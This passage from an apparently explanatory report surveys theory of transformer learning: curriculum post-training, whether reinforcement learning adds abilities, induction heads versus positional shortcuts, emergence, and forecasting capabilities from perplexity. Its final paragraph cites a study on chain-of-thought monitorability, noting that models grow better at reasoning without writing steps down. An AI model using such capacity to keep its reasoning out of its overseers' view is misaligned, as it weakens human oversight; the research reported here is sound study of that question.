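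Every move in the graph is valid, which is an important simplification. The search rewards moves for leaving a cluster without checking whether they are correct, but an unlikely step in a language model's reasoning may well be a mistake. Reinforcement learning in this model only makes existing moves more frequent. During pretraining, the algorithm sets the probability of very unlikely moves to zero, and no later reward can restore them.

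### Training in stages

A model rewarded only for its final answer may almost never produce a correct long solution. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Suzuki also co-authored, analyzes this problem. The base model in the analysis can already carry out each operation, but it chooses at random among about d options at every step. A k-step solution requires k + 1 correct choices, including when to stop, so the model's chance of success is about 1/d^(k+1).

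A correct first choice increases the chance of a reward by only about 1/d^(k+1). Detecting a difference of size g takes about 1/g² samples, so direct training needs about d^(2k+2). In a curriculum, the model learns one additional step at a time, and the difference at each stage is about 1/d. Each stage therefore needs about d² samples, for a total of about (k + 1)d².

Bu and colleagues considered two curricula. One rewards correct intermediate answers at gradually increasing depths. The other gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and gradually shortens this hint. For a parity test with d = 8 and k = 3, the formulas give about 17 million samples for direct training and 256 for a curriculum. In the test itself, direct training took 1,600,076 samples and the curriculum took 76.

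The comparison favours the curricula in one respect, because the theorem allows them k + 1 gradient updates and direct training only one. The curricula also need extra information, either a check on the intermediate answers or the beginnings of correct solutions. This is still less information than the parity theorem requires, since a check only shows whether the answer at a given depth is right.

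The benefit was much smaller on a real language model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), math problems (MATH) and planning tasks in which the model rearranges blocks (Blocksworld). The table gives the percentage of problems that each version solved at least once in a given number of attempts, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Training | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 256 attempts |
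|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 16.0 | 37.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without a curriculum | 4.7 | 33.4 | 50.1 |
| Curriculum with increasing depth | 6.4 | 35.4 | 52.3 |
| Curriculum with decreasing hints | 5.7 | 35.6 | 52.1 |

Both curricula beat direct training, but by only about two percentage points at 256 attempts. The gap may be small because the base model already solved some of the problems without help, and the theory predicts an enormous advantage only when correct solutions are extremely rare.

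### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In the last two theories, reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of real models. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts (this k is unrelated to the number of bits). A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If the base model solves about as many problems as the trained model when both get many attempts, reinforcement learning has probably made the model more reliable without adding much new ability.

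*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still debated, but cites earlier findings that base models catch up when allowed many attempts (large k). *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines cases in which the trained model does better than the base model with one attempt but solves fewer different problems with many. *Neural Thickets* (2026), which studies models whose weights are close to those of a pretrained model, also supports the view that later training selects or sharpens existing skills.

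On the other side, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in stages can take a model beyond what its base model can do. It argues that standard reinforcement learning is limited because the model never earns a reward, and so gets no signal, on the problems that most require new reasoning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that reinforcement learning creates some new attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and removes others. This is evidence that the model's internal structure is not entirely fixed, but the new heads could just make an old skill more reliable.

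Bu and colleagues found evidence for both positions. At 256 attempts, the base model was still 12.9 points behind the model trained without a curriculum, but the gap had narrowed from 17.4 points at 32 attempts and might have kept closing. On the planning tasks, the model trained on a curriculum with decreasing hints solved 3.3% of problems on the first attempt, while the base model solved none. At 256 attempts, however, the base model was slightly ahead, with 13.7% solved compared with 12.4%.

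Their theory also suggests that sampling alone may not show whether training added an ability or made an existing one more likely. With 64 options per step and a solution of eight steps, the base model would need about 10¹⁶ attempts to find the correct chain once. It would fail any practical pass@k test, while a model trained in stages could pass. This would look like a new ability, even though the training had only changed the probabilities of choices that the base model could already make. For solutions this rare, the distinction has little practical meaning.

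## What the theory can and cannot say about emergent capabilities

An emergent capability is an ability that stays near chance in small models and then appears abruptly as model size, data or computing power grows. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims about scale. The weak claim is that error rates fall as a power law of computing power. The strong claim is that new abilities also emerge unexpectedly. They consider the weak claim falsifiable but not the strong one, because the strong claim doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. A theory that predicts emergence would have to specify both.

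*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a sense of emergence from complexity science, in which a few higher-level variables can replace a high-dimensional description of a system. A network that replaces 1,000 input coordinates with ten useful features loosely fits this description. A sudden jump in a benchmark score does not show that such a replacement has occurred.

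Suzuki's papers together suggest three ways an ability could appear suddenly, though they don't contain a general theory of emergence. Pretraining may cover enough tasks to reveal the subspace they share. The data may become varied enough for the model to learn a general rule instead of a shortcut. Or accuracy on the final answer to a long problem may stay at chance until the model has learned all the earlier steps. This grouping is this report's synthesis, and the evidence is stronger for some routes than for others.

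### Enough tasks to reveal a shared subspace

Suppose that every prompt contains 100 worked examples of the cubic task from the earlier sections, with d = 1,000 and r = 10. A model that has not learned the shared subspace fails because it needs about 1,000 examples. Once it has learned the subspace, it needs about 32 by the rate of Nishikawa and colleagues, ignoring constants, so 100 are enough. If the model learns the subspace once pretraining includes enough tasks, the ability could appear suddenly.

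The theorems give a number of pretraining tasks that is enough for a model to acquire a capability. They don't show that a model trained on fewer tasks fails, or that the change from failure to success is quick, so they don't prove that capabilities emerge suddenly.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, provide some independent support. They analyzed linear attention followed by a two-layer nonlinear network, trained on data from several sources with different inputs, tasks and noise. Feature learning emerged only when the task directions had enough structure, meaning they varied more along some directions than others. This suggests that adding tasks whose directions lack this structure would not help. They also experimented with multilingual sentiment analysis, treating each language as a separate source.

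### Enough variety to learn a rule

The evidence is stronger for the second route. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or part of a word) and copies what came next. If "Eiffel Tower" followed "Paris" earlier in a text, the head predicts "Eiffel Tower" after the next "Paris".

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Suzuki co-authored, studies when training produces such a head. Each training sequence contains ℓ irrelevant tokens, a trigger, an output token, another ℓ irrelevant tokens and the trigger again. The model must then predict the output token. Because both runs of irrelevant tokens have the same length, the model can find the answer from position alone. With ℓ = 3, for example, the output is always at position 5 when the second trigger is at position 9. A model that memorizes such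 pairs of positions can reach 100% accuracy in training.

The out-of-distribution test uses unequal gaps. With gaps of 1 and 5, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the output is now at position 3. The shortcut copies an irrelevant token from position 5, while an induction head still copies the correct one.

Kawata and colleagues measure the diversity of the training data by the max-sum ratio. If q_ℓ is the share of sequences with gap ℓ, then

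R = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all gaps).

A low ratio means high diversity. For example, R is 1 if every gap is 3, and about 0.27 if the gaps are spread evenly from 3 to 8.

This ratio comes from the first gradient step, which creates two kinds of link in the attention matrix. A positional link connects two positions, such as 9 and 5, and each gap length creates a different one. A content link connects a trigger to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, and every gap length strengthens the same link. More varied gaps therefore weaken each positional link but not the content link. However, with N different triggers, each gets only 1/N of the content signal.

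The theorem gives two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N. Below the lower threshold, the model copies correctly for every possible pair of gaps, and above the upper one, it fails on some test sequences. (A slide in Suzuki's keynote reverses these inequalities.) The result holds even with unlimited data, so collecting more sequences with the same mix of gaps would not make the model learn the rule instead of the shortcut.

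The choice of gaps also matters. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/10. The table compares three training mixtures that reach it. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so the last column gives the average of ℓ².

| Gaps in the training data | Longest gap | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, starting at 1 | 12,367 | about 51 million |
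| Spread evenly, starting at 10 | 26 | 348 |
| Frequency proportional to length, starting at 1 | 10 | 55 |

Kawata and colleagues proved that the third mixture requires the least possible computation per sequence. Widening the range is very inefficient if short gaps remain common.

In the experiments, a one-layer model did better on unequal gaps as the range of training gaps widened, and it needed a wider range when there were more triggers. Many of its errors were those the shortcut would produce. A three-layer transformer, with all its parameters trained together by a standard optimizer, showed the same pattern, but the transition was less sharp. Some of the abruptness may therefore come from the simplified training.

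### A final answer that depends on every step

With 32 relevant bits, the parity problem from the previous section requires 31 two-bit products. Kim and Suzuki found that the error on these intermediate products could fall substantially while the final answers remained no better than chance. Suzuki (2025) describes a similar delay on a poster for his RIKEN team, in which the test error drops all at once after the training error has finished falling.

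This can happen when all 31 steps in a chain must be right. If errors are independent, 90% accuracy per step gives a correct chain about 4% of the time, while 99% gives one about 73% of the time. In parity, the change comes even later, because two wrong products cancel out and a random guess is right half the time.

| Accuracy per step | All 31 steps right | Parity answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 50.05% |
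| 95% | 20% | 52% |
| 99% | 73% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 97% |

Real models can reach a correct answer even when some of their written steps are wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that in grade-school math, correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. The calculation therefore applies best to tasks in which the model computes its answer from the written steps.

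### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

This arithmetic is also central to a long dispute about emergence. In 2022, 450 researchers compiled BIG-bench, a benchmark of 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Performance on most tasks improved smoothly with model size, but on some it stayed near zero and then jumped. A 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues showed that such jumps are common, according to *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abilities develop gradually and predictably if researchers measure them differently.

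The critics' objection is reasonable for the 31-step task. The per-step accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, and the logarithm of the probability of a correct chain rises from −3.3 to −0.3, but a benchmark that checks only whether the whole chain is right shows a jump from 4% to 73%. Jason Wei restates this objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, using multi-step arithmetic as an example, but doesn't think it disproves emergence. The jump matters in practice to someone who needs a correct final answer.

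Other jumps remain even with a gradual metric. When one-pass gradient descent learns the cubic link with d = 1,000, the overlap with the hidden direction β starts at about 0.03. In an idealized calculation, the overlap reaches 0.1 after 68% of the time it takes to reach 0.9, and the model then explains only about a millionth of the target's variance. After 94% of that time, the overlap is 0.5 and the model explains 1.6% of the variance. The explained variance rises to 53% in the remaining time.

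Squared error reflects partial success, but here it would show very little until near the end. The overlap would show progress earlier, since it has grown 16-fold by the 94% mark, but calculating it requires knowing β, which the model has yet to learn.

Learning this abrupt can be compatible with the smooth fall in a language model's total loss. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that many sudden transitions can add up to a smooth curve. Their network learns a weighted sum of many single-index functions, each with its own direction, and they treat each function as a separate skill. The network learns each skill abruptly, but takes longer to learn those with smaller weights.

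If the weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the tenth skill takes about ten times as long to learn as the first. About 5.8% of the original error remains after ten skills, and about 3.0% after twenty. Doubling the training time therefore roughly halves the error, as in a scaling law. The hundredth skill accounts for only 0.006% of the original error, so learning it would barely change the total. A smooth loss curve can therefore be easy to extrapolate even when we can't tell from it which ability comes next.

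### How much the simplifications matter

All of these results depend on artificial data. In the parity theorem, each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If each bit were instead +1 three times out of four, and eight bits were relevant, each relevant bit would have a covariance of about 0.006 with the label, while irrelevant bits would have none. With 200,000 examples, this signal would be about three times the noise, so a learner could find the bits one at a time. Text has many uneven frequencies, so a task that is nearly impossible in the theory could be much easier in practice.

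Some later work makes weaker assumptions about the data. Demir and Doğan allow inputs to vary more in some directions than in others, but still assume the inputs are Gaussian. Suzuki's keynote describes work with Ryotaro Kawata in which a prompt is a mixture of documents and the tokens can follow a broad class of smooth distributions. A two-layer transformer attains the best possible error rate in that setting, but the theorem concerns statistical accuracy, not whether gradient descent finds the right weights.

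Ren and colleagues relax two other assumptions by using a target with many relevant directions and training both layers of the network at once. An earlier analysis that trained the layers separately needed a number of neurons that grows like P^(1/a), where P is the number of skills and a is the smallest weight. With ten skills and a = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁰ neurons if the constant in the exponent is 1. Training both layers together requires only slightly more neurons than skills, so the simplification of training them separately made learning look harder than it is. But the directions still have to be perpendicular, which real skills probably are not.

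The single large gradient step is a more serious limitation for predicting emergence. It determines whether the shortcut or the induction head is stronger at the start of training, but many more steps could change that. The three-layer experiment suggests that diversity still matters after ordinary training. Kawata and colleagues also give their one-layer model the identity of the previous token at every position, which a transformer would normally need another layer to compute.

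The bounds can also be very loose. In one example with 16 tokens, two triggers and gaps from 3 to 8, the finite-sample theorem requires about 38 million training sequences, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, 8,192 were enough to make the induction signal dominant.

Locating a jump requires both a bound like this and a proof that the model fails before the threshold. Kawata et al. and Ren et al. provide such proofs for their models.

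Such simple models are still worth studying because researchers can vary size, variety and document length separately in a synthetic task. In a real corpus, these tend to grow together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced a new ability. The theorems also predict orderings that don't depend on the missing constants: networks learn stronger features before weaker ones, longer gaps discourage the shortcut more than short ones do, and the context length depends more on r than on d. The GPT-2 experiments in an earlier section support the last prediction.

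Researchers could test the prediction about variety by training two language models on the same amount of text and varying the distances between repeated names in only one corpus. They could then compare how well the models copy over distances that did not appear in training.

### What a forecast would require

Forecasting a real ability from these theorems would require measuring quantities such as r, Q and the diversity of the data, and errors in those measurements could change the forecast greatly. The softmax bound on context length grows as r^1.5 for the cubic link, so overestimating r by a factor of ten would raise the forecast 32-fold. The bound on pretraining tasks grows as d^(Q+2), so using Q = 3 instead of Q = 2 would raise it a thousandfold when d = 1,000. Q is also defined only for Gaussian inputs and a suitable link function, so it has no obvious value for a task like debugging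 a program.

Diversity may be easier to measure, since researchers can count the distances between repeated words in a corpus. But the max-sum ratio is relevant only because the two gaps in each training sequence are equal. In ordinary text, the position of a name's second appearance doesn't reveal where the first one was. Researchers would need to know which shortcuts real text allows, then find a similar measure for those.

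There is also little direct evidence that language tasks share a low-dimensional subspace. The example in Suzuki's keynote is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images that have 784 pixels each but an intrinsic dimension of about 13.4. Engineers often adapt language models to a new task by making only a low-rank change to the weights, which suggests that individual tasks may need few dimensions but doesn't show that different tasks use the same ones.

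In the abstract of his 2025 tutorial, Suzuki stresses the need to understand "the learning principles behind the scaling law". That goal is explanatory, and he makes no claims there about forecasting particular abilities or about the risks they might bring.

Forecasters usually extrapolate from measurements instead of using a theory of learning. They can use a combined benchmark score, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, or pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying emergence by loss instead of model size or training compute.

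OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also argued for tracking progress this way in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation dataset, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The post forecasts further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, but the forecast does not specify which ones.

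Even the timing is uncertain, because the rate at which models improve can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

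Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that at a fixed perplexity, open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch index rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also applies to the leading closed models, a theory of pretraining alone would not explain a large part of their progress.

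A lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more accurate model can have worse perplexity, depending on how confident each model is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report that Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is detached from actionable evaluations.

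*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), found that lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing down its steps. This fits the theoretical result that a transformer can learn from written steps and later do the same computation internally. But the finding is an empirical regularity that has not been derived from Suzuki's theorems, and the theorems do not predict the loss at which a model will be able to solve a particular problem without written steps.
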